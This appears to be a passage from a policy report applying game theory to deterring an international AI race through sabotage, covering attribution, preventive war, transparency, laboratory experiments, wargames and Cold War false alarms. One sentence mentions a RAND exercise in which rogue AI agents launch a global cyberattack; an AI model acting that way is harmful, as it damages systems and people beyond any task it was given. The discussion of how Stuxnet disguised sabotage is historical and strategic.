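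A state can also forge the evidence. American officials said that Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to disrupt computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues find that an attacker does best to imitate states that are aggressive, easy to detect and easy to identify, because the victim readily believes evidence against them. In a contest between the United States and China, a third country attacking one would find the other an obvious state to imitate. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves open whether AI will make such forgeries easier to expose. AI can analyze more evidence than human investigators, but many attackers may use similar AI tools, and an AI system might copy another attacker's style.

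### Committing to an answer

Like the deterrer in the inspection game, a victim that could commit to a response beforehand would also consider the attacks its threat deterred. Baliga and colleagues prove that no attacker attacks more often when the victim can commit than when it cannot, and that the victim's best plan with commitment is more aggressive after at least some signals. A government might commit through a published doctrine or through standing orders that let commanders respond without further approval.

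A defender that can commit to a plan may do best to retaliate less after some signals, as another of their examples shows. Strong evidence appears after half of attacks and a sixth of the time when there is no attack. Ambiguous evidence appears a third of the time in either case. Without commitment, attackers strike at every opportunity, and the defender retaliates half the time after either kind of evidence. With commitment, the defender retaliates three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence. The half of attackers with little to gain then give up. Retaliating after ambiguous evidence deters no one, because that evidence is equally likely with or without an attack. Such retaliation seemed worthwhile without commitment only because attacks were so common. Once half of the attackers give up, the chance that ambiguous evidence reflects a real attack falls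 from 50 to 25 percent.

In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, an essay for general readers, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky recommend firm retaliation when the culprit is clear and restraint when it isn't. They oppose a proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory, because a server's location is weak evidence of who was behind the attack.

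They also advise a defender to direct its extra threats at the adversaries that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive. In the three-state example, no threat of this size would stop the rival once it gained 15 from sabotage. The third state would stop its sabotage if the victim committed to retaliating slightly more than half the time when evidence pointed to that state. But all evidence against the third state would then be false, and two thirds of it would come from the rival's sabotage. The victim would wrongly punish the third state in about 5 percent of periods to prevent sabotage that had occurred in about 15 percent. This is worthwhile only if sabotage does enough harm, and the third state is unlikely to consider it worthwhile.

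*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses to attacks on its AI infrastructure, such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences. It would keep the detailed plan largely classified and publish a shorter, vaguer version. Baliga and colleagues' model gives two reasons for caution. An attacker can't adjust its behavior to the plan if it doesn't know which evidence would trigger a response. Mild responses can also weaken deterrence if the victim uses them when it would otherwise have responded more harshly. Adding a more destructive option always strengthens deterrence in the model, since the victim can still choose a milder response when in doubt. The result for missiles was less favorable in the inspection game because they replaced cyberattacks there instead of being added as another option.

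A firm policy of retaliation also creates a problem for sabotage deterrence, because a state that sabotages a rival's AI project is itself an attacker in this model. If the rival has promised to punish every attack on its data centers, the deterrer stands to lose more by acting on an alarm, which makes its own threat less credible.

### Sabotage that the victim takes for bad luck

A deterrer can avoid retaliation by making its sabotage look like an accident. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Sanger (2012) reported in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* that the American and Israeli attackers wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. The worm sent normal readings to the control room while the machines broke. Iranian managers fired people and shut down whole groups of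 164 centrifuges to look for the problem. These centrifuges often broke anyway (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*), which made the disguise plausible. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes the security analyst Ralph Langner's estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack.

Some officials thought the program set Iran back by 18 months to two years, and others doubted it. Either way, a government that believes its engineers are incompetent will hire better ones, and it has no reason to conclude that enriching uranium brings punishment. Hidden sabotage can delay a project, but it cannot work as a threat until the victim recognizes it.

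Suppose a deterrer strikes after every alarm, with the single-encounter numbers used earlier (*d* = 0.6, *f* = 0.1, G = 10 and L = 20), but the rival recognizes only some of the strikes and attributes the rest to faults that it would have had anyway. The rival then counts only the recognized strikes as a consequence of racing. By the strike-rate formula, it must recognize at least 62.5 percent of the strikes to be deterred. If it recognized only half, it would keep racing, although sabotage would ruin three races in five.

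Sabotage can deter a rival that does not know who did it, as long as the rival learns that racing leads to sabotage. A deterrer might therefore leave obvious signs of tampering but hide its own identity. This would protect the deterrer, but the victim might punish another state instead, and later accidents would look suspicious. Baliga and colleagues suggest that uncertainty might sometimes contain such a conflict, since a state that suffers retaliation by mistake may not know whom to strike back at. In their essay, they also imagine a conflict that escalates, in which the United States blames China for an Iranian theft of military secrets and the two exchange attacks until American missiles kill Chinese programmers.

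Even a victim that identifies the saboteur may mistake the attack for unprovoked aggression, unless the saboteur warns it beforehand or afterwards admits responsibility and explains why. Langner expected some later attackers to claim credit openly, but according to Sanger, President Obama worried that any American admission of using cyberweapons would help other countries, terrorists or hackers justify their own attacks.

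## Uncertainty, preventive strikes and the effects of transparency

In the cases so far, the deterrer attacks because it suspects its rival of racing. A state that expects to be much weaker than its rival in a few years might also attack, even if the rival has broken no agreement. Political scientists call this preventive war and have studied it mostly for rising powers and nuclear programs. Applying their results to AI is therefore an extrapolation, and the worked numbers below are illustrations.

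### War with nothing hidden

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why they may fight anyway, even if each knows everything about the other. A state that is about to become stronger cannot bind itself to keep a bargain once it has done so.

Suppose two states divide an income of 1 each year. A war would permanently destroy 20 percent of that income and give the rest to the winner. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 0.40 a year to each. From next year, one of them, the rising state, will have a 90 percent chance. It could then get 0.72 by fighting, so it will accept nothing less. The most it can credibly offer its rival for peace is the whole income this year and 0.28 in every later year. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9,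 this averages 0.35 a year, which is less than the 0.40 from fighting now, so the declining state attacks at once. Both states then expect 0.40 a year, when an equal split would have given them 0.50. The rising state would promise the equal split, but a year later it would gain by breaking the promise.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the same 40-point change took ten years, at four points a year, the rising state could compensate its rival each year and there would be no war. For very patient states facing a sudden change, Powell's condition for war is

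Δ(1 − ℓ) > ℓ

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and ℓ is the share of income that war destroys. A jump from an even chance to certain victory leads to war only if the war would destroy less than a third of the income. A nuclear war would destroy far more. But the formula assumes that the weaker state could still inflict that loss after the change, which gives it something to bargain with. If superintelligence allowed one side to disarm the other at no cost, the loser could expect nothing afterwards and would prefer any war now that left it with something.

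Powell shows that an advantage in striking first works like a shift in power, because a state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to attack first. If war destroys 20 percent of the income, patient states cannot settle once striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Powell also notes that a state may attack for a separate reason, because deterring a rival indefinitely may cost more than trying to remove the threat once. Sabotage deterrence requires years of surveillance and a constant supply of ways into the rival's computers, so a government might tire of paying for it.

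### Strikes on programs that may not exist

In Powell's example, everyone can see the change coming. Monteiro argues in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that economic growth rarely changes the balance of power that quickly. Most large, rapid changes come from military investments, which a state chooses to make. If a rival could see that choice perfectly, it would respond with war, and the state, expecting this, would not invest. Preventive war therefore requires doubt about whether the investment has begun.

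Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, develop this argument and apply it to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States went to war partly to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, but found no active program. Iraq could not easily have proved that it had none.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state secretly decides whether to invest. Its rival discovers an investment with probability *d* and attacks if it finds one. The rival never sees false evidence, but when it sees nothing, it must decide whether to attack on suspicion. Suppose that a successful investment would transfer 10 from the rival to the investor, that investing uses up 3 and that the rival loses 4 in a war. The investor loses only its wasted investment in a war, because in peacetime the rival concedes no more than the investor could have won by fighting. The model's formulas then give these results.

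| Detection probability *d* | Chance that the state invests | Chance of war | Share of wars against a state that did not invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 66% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 53% | 61% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 53% | 18% |
| Above 0.7 | 0% | 0% | – |

Many of these wars are mistaken even though the false-alarm probability *f* is zero throughout. In the inspection games, a deterrer attacked an innocent state because of a false alarm. Here it attacks because it has found no evidence of investment but still suspects it. Debs and Monteiro prove in general that better intelligence makes war less likely. Better intelligence also makes finding nothing stronger evidence that the state isn't investing, so the rival attacks less often on suspicion alone, and the state invests more often. Only when *d* passes 0.7 is a secret success too unlikely to justify the investment,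 and then both the investment and the war disappear. A modest improvement in American intelligence on Chinese AI might therefore lead to fewer strikes and more racing.

Worryingly, a larger share of wars are mistaken when the rival loses less by attacking. With *d* at 0.6, reducing the rival's loss from war from 4 to 2 lowers the chance of war from 53 to 42 percent but doubles the share of wars that are mistaken to 36 percent. A government needs less suspicion to justify an attack when it has less to lose, and it would lose far less by covertly sabotaging a data center than by invading.

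Suspicion can also grow over time. In Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), a nuclear program passes from an early stage to an advanced one and then to a bomb, and a rival state occasionally learns which stage the program has reached. The rival attacks if it learns that the program is advanced, and becomes steadily more worried if it learns nothing. Suppose the program has a 20 percent chance each year of reaching the advanced stage and, once there, a 30 percent chance each year of producing a bomb. By Bas and Coe's formula, the rival's estimate of the chance that the program is advanced rises from zero to 15 percent after one year without news, 25 percent after two and 41 percent after five. A rival that attacked at 40 percent would do so in the fifth year, with about a 60 percent chance that the program was still in its early stage.

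For AI, the early stage might be ordinary frontier research and the advanced stage an intelligence recursion. Suspicion could then build up within months. If the chance of moving to the next stage were 50 percent per quarter at both stages, the estimated probability that the program is in the advanced stage would reach 50 percent after two quarters without news. A reliable report that the program is still in its early stage returns this estimate to zero, so inspections can prevent attacks even if they never catch anyone. In the nuclear example, if such reports arrived in half of all years, only 3 percent of five-year periods would pass without one.

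*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* warns that better monitoring, or delaying a program, may encourage proliferation. The formula suggests one reason. If sabotage halved the yearly chance of reaching the advanced stage to 10 percent, the rival's estimate would never pass 26 percent, however long it detected nothing. The rival would therefore never attack on suspicion, and the program could continue until someone caught it at the advanced stage. If the rival learned the stage in half of all years, a program that reached the advanced stage would produce a bomb before discovery 46 percent of the time. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* lists sabotage among the measures that can backfire in this way. Delay still helps because a slower program takes longer to become dangerous, but it also makes the program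 safer to continue.

In later work, Bas and Coe find that states agree to stop nuclear programs either early, when a program is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success, but not in between. Because a late deal has to offer more, a state that expects one will refuse an early deal. A government might similarly push its AI program toward a recursion to win concessions for stopping. Its rival would find it hard to tell this from a real bid for dominance, and might attack before making an offer.

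### The fear of being struck first

A state may attack a rival that it believes would prefer peace, merely because it worries that the rival fears being attacked. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008 working paper, published as an article in 2010) studies this fear in a game where two groups decide in every period whether to attack. Let C, T, R and S now stand for the value of a state's whole future: C if peace lasts, T if it attacks a peaceful rival, R if both attack together and S if it is attacked while at peace.

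If both sides know all the payoffs, peace is possible whenever C is at least T. S doesn't matter, because a state that expects peace never expects to be attacked. Chassang and Padro i Miquel then assume that the value of peace varies a little and that each side gets its own slightly inaccurate estimate of it. Each side attacks when its estimate is low enough. A state whose estimate is exactly on the borderline can't tell whether its rival's estimate is a little higher or a little lower, so it faces about an even chance of being attacked. It therefore compares the average of C and S with the average of T and R, and two equally armed states can keep the peace only if

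C − T > R − S

The left side is what a state would lose by attacking a peaceful rival, and the right side is what it would gain by attacking a rival that was about to attack anyway. This condition applies even when the errors in the estimates are very small.

Suppose both states acquire a weapon that makes every kind of conflict more destructive, especially for the side hit first.

| | Before the weapon | After the weapon |
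|---|---|---|
| Lasting peace (C) | 10 | 10 |
| Attacking a peaceful rival (T) | 8 | 7 |
| Attacking together (R) | 4 | 3 |
| Being attacked while at peace (S) | 3 | −2 |
| Loss from attacking a peaceful rival (C − T) | 2 | 3 |
| Gain from attacking a hostile one (R − S) | 1 | 5 |

With full information, the weapon strengthens deterrence, because a state that attacks a peaceful rival now loses 3 instead of 2. But if states have small private doubts, the weapon causes peace to break down, because a borderline state expects a payoff of 4 from holding back and 5 from attacking.

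Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that extremely destructive weapons deter, because it hardly matters who struck first when both sides are ruined, while weapons of intermediate power can be destabilizing. They suggest that this might explain why nuclear weapons helped prevent direct war between the superpowers during the Cold War, while automatic rifles have fueled civil wars. Tools for sabotaging AI projects seem closer to weapons of intermediate power. A state that disabled its rival's data centers first might keep most of its own, and it would then lead the race until the rival finished repairs.

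How much this matters depends on how long the setback lasts. In the yearly racing game with Gan's payoffs, a state caught holding back loses only 0.4 more than if it had raced too, because it starts racing the next year. If the states respond to a race by racing forever, the same condition raises the minimum discount factor only from 0.32 to 0.42. If being caught unprepared meant losing control of the future, S could be low enough to undo a truce that otherwise seemed stable.

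In this model, inequality can be safer than equal strength because it can remove the fear on both sides. A much stronger state has little to fear from an attack, and a much weaker one gains little by attacking first. But the weaker state must keep enough weapons to make an unprovoked attack on it unattractive. A lead in AI backed by nothing else would make the follower less secure on both counts if it also neutralized the follower's weapons.

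If everyone knows all the payoffs, a promise by other countries to stop a conflict after a delay makes peace harder to sustain, because it spares the attacker a long war. If countries have private doubts about the payoffs, the promise may help, because it also limits the victim's losses. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that the promise is most useful when the first attacker's advantage grows over time. A promise by allies to lend computing power to a country whose data centers had been sabotaged might have a similar effect.

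*The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that one side's aggression makes the other more aggressive if conflict is cheap and striking first brings a large advantage, and more cautious otherwise. Covert cyberattacks on AI projects are cheap, and they may well favor whoever goes first. Fear could therefore spread most easily on the lower rungs of the MAIM escalation ladder, although each attack there does less damage.

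### When more information helps

If uncertainty causes wars, transparency should prevent them, but contributors to Perry World House's volume of essays disagree about this. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge each other, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage answers that speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety.

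Knowing a rival's progress can make a state either more or less likely to skip safety tests. Suppose a state may be anywhere from 12 months behind its rival to 12 months ahead, with every gap equally likely, and skipping a test would save three months. If neither state knows the gap, skipping the test raises a state's chance of finishing first by 12.5 percentage points. If both know it, skipping can matter only when the gap is under three months, which is true a quarter of the time. If each government would accept the extra danger for a gain of 10 points, both always skip the test when they don't know the gap and are tempted only in close races when they do, so knowing the gap makes the race safer. If each would demand a gain of 20 points, neither skips the test without knowing the gap, but both are tempted if they know the race is close, so knowing the gap makes the race more dangerous.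 Publishing capabilities should therefore help most when governments are already reckless, and do most harm between careful rivals who turn out to be level.

Learning more about a rival's intentions doesn't always bring peace either, because uncertainty can delay a war that clear information would bring on. Powell points out that Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made larger and larger concessions to find out whether they would satisfy him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than accommodate.

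In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons when doing so would save both sides money. They find that the main obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to assure a state that its rival is complying, but not so much that it threatens the rival's security. They show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both sides may arm. The information used to check an agreement can also reveal military capabilities or targets, according to the Belfer Center's description of its seminar *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*.

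Powell's first-strike condition shows how a small increase in the advantage of striking first might make a settlement impossible. Suppose war destroys 20 percent of the income the two states are dividing, and a state wins 60 percent of the time if it strikes first and 40 percent if it is struck first. The gap of 20 points is below the limit of 25, so the states can settle. Now suppose inspectors learn where each side's data centers draw their power and keep their backups, and this changes the chances to 65 and 35 percent. The gap is then 30 points, and no settlement can remove the incentive to strike first, even if the inspections proved that neither side was racing.

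Sabotage deterrence makes this tradeoff sharper than it is in ordinary arms control. Arms inspectors learn about potential targets as an awkward side effect of their work, but a state that relies on sabotage needs that information, and Barnett and Scher want projects to stay open enough for rivals to interfere. A government has good reason to refuse visits that would show its rival exactly how to disable its AI industry, but it might accept an inspection that showed only what its chips had been computing. Satellites already reveal the largest sites, so the details that matter most are inside them, and an agreement could keep many of those details out of the inspectors' reports.

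AI poses a further problem because its civilian and military uses are so hard to separate. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this dilemma for military technology in general. Vaynman and Volpe's chapter in the Perry World House volume places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. A treaty that limited only military AI would require inspectors to examine both economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead form a cartel to make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example through watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to profitable markets.

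Such standards would lower *f*, because fewer commercial projects would look threatening. They would do less to identify an intelligence recursion, which a company could begin for commercial reasons on ordinary hardware. A state that feared the recursion itself would therefore learn little from a correct "civilian" label.

Uncertainty sometimes makes agreement easier. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings hedge by adopting agreements with light monitoring, while states that had expected to be deceived take a calculated risk on agreements with intrusive monitoring. Washington and Beijing mostly expect deception on AI, so by this account a change of leadership on either side would be the time to ask for thorough inspections.

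### Signals of restraint

Another approach is for the leading state to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. Patell and Guest call such an attack "trampling". Hendrycks and Khoja think that kind of trust is unavailable, and Powell's analysis explains why it is hard to earn. Patell and Guest take the problem seriously but doubt that rivals would need complete reassurance.

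Suppose a rival would lose 100 if a dominant United States attacked it and 15 if it started a preventive war. It would start the war if it put the chance of being attacked above 15 percent. If it were certain that AI could give the United States a decisive advantage and that the United States would get it, American promises would have to convince it that the chance of an attack was below 15 percent. If it thought each of those developments only 50 percent likely, and independent of the other, it could tolerate up to a 60 percent chance that a dominant United States would attack. Patell and Guest make this point without numbers. They add that a rival expecting to catch up eventually would need the promises to last only until then.

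A state usually shows good faith by doing something costly, but many costly signals prove nothing here. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 15 to the United States, and an aggressive American government would gain another 40 by attacking its rivals later. A restrained government would accept a loss of at most 15 to send a signal that prevented the war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 55 to look restrained until it was strong enough to attack. A cost the government commits to in advance therefore can't show which type it is, whether that cost falls due at once (a sunk cost) or in later installments.

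Costs that depend on later conduct are more useful. In a tying-hands signal, a government makes a public promise, and if it breaks the promise, voters might punish it or other countries might stop trusting it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain, and a state with a decisive advantage would care little what other countries thought. A deposit in escrow, which the United States would lose only if it attacked, does not depend on anyone's opinion. In the example, a deposit worth more than 40 would make even an aggressive government prefer restraint. But AI may also make the country so rich that a deposit fixed beforehand would be trivial, and somebody would have to keep the money out of reach of a state that powerful.

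Patell and Guest describe two reasons why signals that work in ordinary diplomacy may fail. The "power shift problem" is that a rival can infer little from a government's conduct today about how it will act after an enormous gain in strength. The "type shift problem" is that a government's aims can change, because its leaders change their minds or lose office. Regular diplomacy can help with the second problem by renewing assurances, although statements that require no sacrifice carry limited weight.

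The strongest assurance would be to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. American developers might build AI systems that lacked the dangerous abilities, or that refused to use them even when the government asked. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits. A rival would need to verify both that the known systems obeyed the rule and that no secret ones existed. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States, which would give the rival the kind of target list that makes states resist inspection.

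Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining weaker measures, such as diplomacy, rules about national sovereignty in the documents that define how AI systems should behave, and legal limits on military use. Some of these could start soon. The measures would not reassure a rival convinced that America was certain to dominate and eager to attack, but they might move a less certain rival below its threshold for war.

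### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, work through three scenarios and judge war to be unlikely. They find it more likely, however, that a state would go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Powell's condition may explain the difference. The expected change in power could be equally large in both cases, but a state that already had AGI might expect to win with few losses, so ℓ would be smaller. The greater danger may therefore come after one side has won the race, when the winner sees its rival catching up.

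In the Perry World House volume, James Fearon gives a reason to think that power would shift less than many people expect. He argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in one strike, or build a perfect defense. Nobody could test such a plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, random movements, computers kept off networks and other ways to deliver a warhead. If he is right, a beaten rival could still make a war ruinous, and Powell's condition would rarely hold.

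Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, correct or not. He groups the ways to avert an attack into protecting AI projects, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring or rewarding the potential attacker. Protection weakens deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, because a hardened project is harder to sabotage and a hidden one gives rivals fewer signals, which makes them more suspicious.

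In the earlier example, a rival attacked if it put the chance of being trampled above 15 percent. Suppose its leaders are certain that a dominant America would attack and think America has an even chance of getting powerful AI first. If they largely agree with Fearon and put the chance that such AI brings a decisive advantage at 20 percent, they estimate a 10 percent chance of being trampled and wait. If their advisers persuade them that the chance of a decisive advantage is 40 percent, their estimate rises to 20 percent and they attack, even if Fearon is right.

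## How people and governments react to noisy signals

The models usually allow several stable patterns of behavior, nearly always including permanent racing, so only evidence can show which one people settle into. Some evidence comes from experiments in which economists paid students to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with unreliable signals, and from games in which security researchers had people play rival governments. There are also real cases from the Cold War, when officials in Washington and Moscow had to decide whether to believe warnings of nuclear attack that turned out to be false.

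### One signal for both players

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, recruited 240 undergraduates in Ohio. Each match had a 10 percent chance of ending after every period, which amounts to a δ of 0.9. Mutual cooperation earned each player 25 points a period and mutual defection 16. A player who defected alone got 28, and the other got 15. Neither player saw the other's choice. Both saw a noisy number that averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had. As with world chip prices, nobody could tell from a low number who was responsible.

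The size of the noise varied between sessions. In one control version, players saw each other's choices but changed partners every period, and in the other they saw no number. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is constant mutual defection and 100 is constant mutual cooperation. The middle column shows the highest average payoff two players could get in an equilibrium where both follow the same rule.

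| Average size of the noise | Best equilibrium | Players' actual score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 85 |
| 1 | 95 | 77 |
| 4 | 49 | 70 |
| 10 | 0 | 47 |
| No number shown | 0 | 27 |
| New partner every period | 0 | 42 |

In one experiment, noise reduced cooperation, as the theory predicts, but players did worse than the best equilibrium when the signal was good and better when it was poor. Aoyagi and Fréchette, who ran the experiment, suggest that simple mistakes may explain both results, since a cooperative player's mistake sets off punishment, while an uncooperative player's mistake produces some cooperation. When the signal was noisiest, players scored about as well as people who changed partners every period and so had no future cooperation with a partner to protect. Cooperation at that level apparently doesn't depend on any threat, so only cooperation above it is evidence that deterrence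 works.

Players mostly followed a simpler rule than grim trigger. They cooperated if the latest number was above some threshold, defected if it was below, and went back to cooperating once the number rose above the threshold again.

Players also needed practice to respond to the level of noise. Average scores were almost identical in the first match whatever the noise, and did not differ clearly until the third. By the last match, 85 percent of players opened by cooperating in the versions where cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 41 percent in the others. Two governments deciding whether to race for superintelligence will not have had that practice, so they may respond to the quality of their intelligence much less sensibly than experienced players did.

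### Giving the benefit of the doubt

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports an experiment in which the alarm did show who was responsible. The 384 subjects, at a Harvard laboratory, played matches in which each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. In the main versions, the computer reversed each player's choice one time in eight. The player was told, but the partner saw only the resulting move. In the terms used for AI rivals, *d* was 0.875 and *f* was 0.125. Over eight rounds, roughly the average match length, two players who always chose to cooperate would have an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one apparent defection between them.

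The payoffs also varied. In the version least favorable to cooperation, the gain from defecting once was twice the value of mutual cooperation over mutual defection, and constant defection was the only equilibrium. Players still cooperated 32 percent of the time. They cooperated 49 percent of the time when the gain equaled the value of cooperation, and about 60 percent of the time when it was two thirds or one third of that value. With Gan's payoffs, the gain is 0.7 and the value of cooperation is 1.5, so the ratio is 47 percent, between the two versions most favorable to cooperation.

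For the most favorable payoffs, there were also sessions with fewer errors or none.

| Chance that the computer reversed a move | Cooperation overall | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A low rate of errors did no measurable harm, because players became more tolerant. Many wrote afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to error and had switched to defection only after two or three. Common strategies included tit-for-two-tats, in which a player retaliates only after two defections in a row, and versions of grim trigger that wait for two or three bad rounds. The effect looks reliable, since FORRT's catalog of repeated studies lists a successful 2016 replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

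Tolerance of this kind is not always an equilibrium strategy. Tit-for-two-tats is not one in any of the four payoff versions, because a partner can defect every other round without facing retaliation. Some subjects also reported cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping that the partner would blame the computer. Few players seem to have used either way of exploiting tolerance, since neither had a significant share in the statistical estimates. A government with professional strategists might be more systematic, racing in short bursts that its rival would take for false alarms.

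With the most favorable payoffs, an estimated 23 percent of players always defected when one move in eight went wrong, compared with 5 percent when one in sixteen did. Noise therefore seems to have affected which strategy people chose at the start as well as how they reacted to each other later.

### Private signals in the laboratory

In theory, grim trigger fails when signals are private and independent. Aoyagi and colleagues tested how much this matters with 206 subjects in New York. They compared three versions of a game, all with the same average payoffs and again a continuation probability of 0.9. In one version, players saw each other's choices. In the other two, they saw signals that were wrong 10 percent of the time, which were public in one version and private in the other.

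| What players saw | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The other's actual choice | 65% | 46% |
| Noisy signals, visible to both | 73% | 58% |
| A noisy signal, private | 61% | 46% |

These figures come from the last four matches of each session. Players with private signals did no worse than those with perfect information, and players with noisy public signals did better. Tolerance again helps to explain the result. The common cooperative strategies in both noisy versions forgave a first bad signal, but those under perfect information did not. If two players with noisy public signals defected forever after the first bad signal, they would get only 37 percent of the benefit of cooperation. Players with private signals were slower than those with public ones to resume cooperation after a breakdown. In the 2019 journal version, Aoyagi and colleagues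 conclude that these changes in strategy reduce the efficiency lost to noise.

The results count against one of the theoretical solutions for private signals, belief-free strategies, which keep the other player indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In the simplest of these, noise makes punishment less accurate, so a player has to react more strongly to each signal to compensate. With these payoffs, a player should be 37 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a good signal than after a bad one if the signals are noisy, and 29 points if they are perfect. The subjects instead reacted more strongly to perfect signals. People seem to discount doubtful signals, even if doing so weakens the other player's incentive to cooperate.

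Cooperation was easier in all three experiments than it would be in a real rivalry. In Ohio, a player facing a defector lost only 1 point, or less than 2 cents, by cooperating instead of defecting, which made it easy to give someone the benefit of the doubt. The players knew the exact error rate and payoffs, and nobody could end the contest by winning it. The New York subjects saw both sides' complete choices and signals after each match, so they could learn how often an alarm had been false, which intelligence agencies seldom find out.

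Evidence from businesses with more at stake is less reassuring. Green and Porter's theory of price wars assumes that no cartel member cheats. But Aoyagi and Fréchette recount that in 1994 the economist Glenn Ellison re-examined the records of the American railroad cartel of the 1880s, found signs of secret price cutting, and estimated that the price wars were not severe enough to deter it. Some of the price wars were therefore probably responses to real cheating.

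### Playing governments

Wargames use people with some knowledge of policy instead of students, and a scenario instead of payoffs. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the AI race, teams play AI companies and governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that believe they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers have become more worried about this over time. The behavior resembles preventive war more than a response to an alarm, since a government can see that it is behind without any evidence of cheating.

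RAND's game Breakwater, in which players act as rival AI powers unsure of how soon decisive AI will arrive, is closer still to the problem of sabotage deterrence. RAND describes the findings of its 2026 report on the game, *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, as initial observations. They are therefore more useful for suggesting how a crisis might start than for estimating how often one would.

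Players can also misread a signal that was meant to calm them. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams. The Americans believed they were signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. In the models, a false alarm is a measurement error with a fixed probability. In the simulation, the Americans' attempt to signal restraint caused the alarm. Better sensors would not have helped, because the Chinese team saw clearly what the Americans were doing and misinterpreted it.

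In another RAND exercise, participants played senior American officials advising the president after rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, they needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. That is encouraging for a country that might be blamed by mistake.

These wargames provide stronger evidence the more times they are run under controlled conditions. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks argues for designing wargames like scientific experiments, with enough repetitions for statistical tests. If three sessions out of ten ended in an attack, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. Showing reliably that a rule change, such as adding inspections, had cut the rate from 50 to 30 percent would take about 90 sessions of each version, more than most officials have time for.

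### Two false warnings of nuclear attack

On the morning of November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack, as did screens at the Pentagon and at the Nebraska headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces. Duty officers contacted the crews who ran the warning satellites and radars, none of whom had detected a missile, and concluded within about six minutes that the warning was false. By then fighter planes had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. The warning came from training software that had fed a simulated attack to the live displays.

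Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. Relations with Washington were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker near Moscow, could not yet check the warning against ground radar, because missiles that had just taken off would still have been below the horizon. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds were about even. He explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system and that staff who checked the satellite data separately had seen no missiles. Investigators blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

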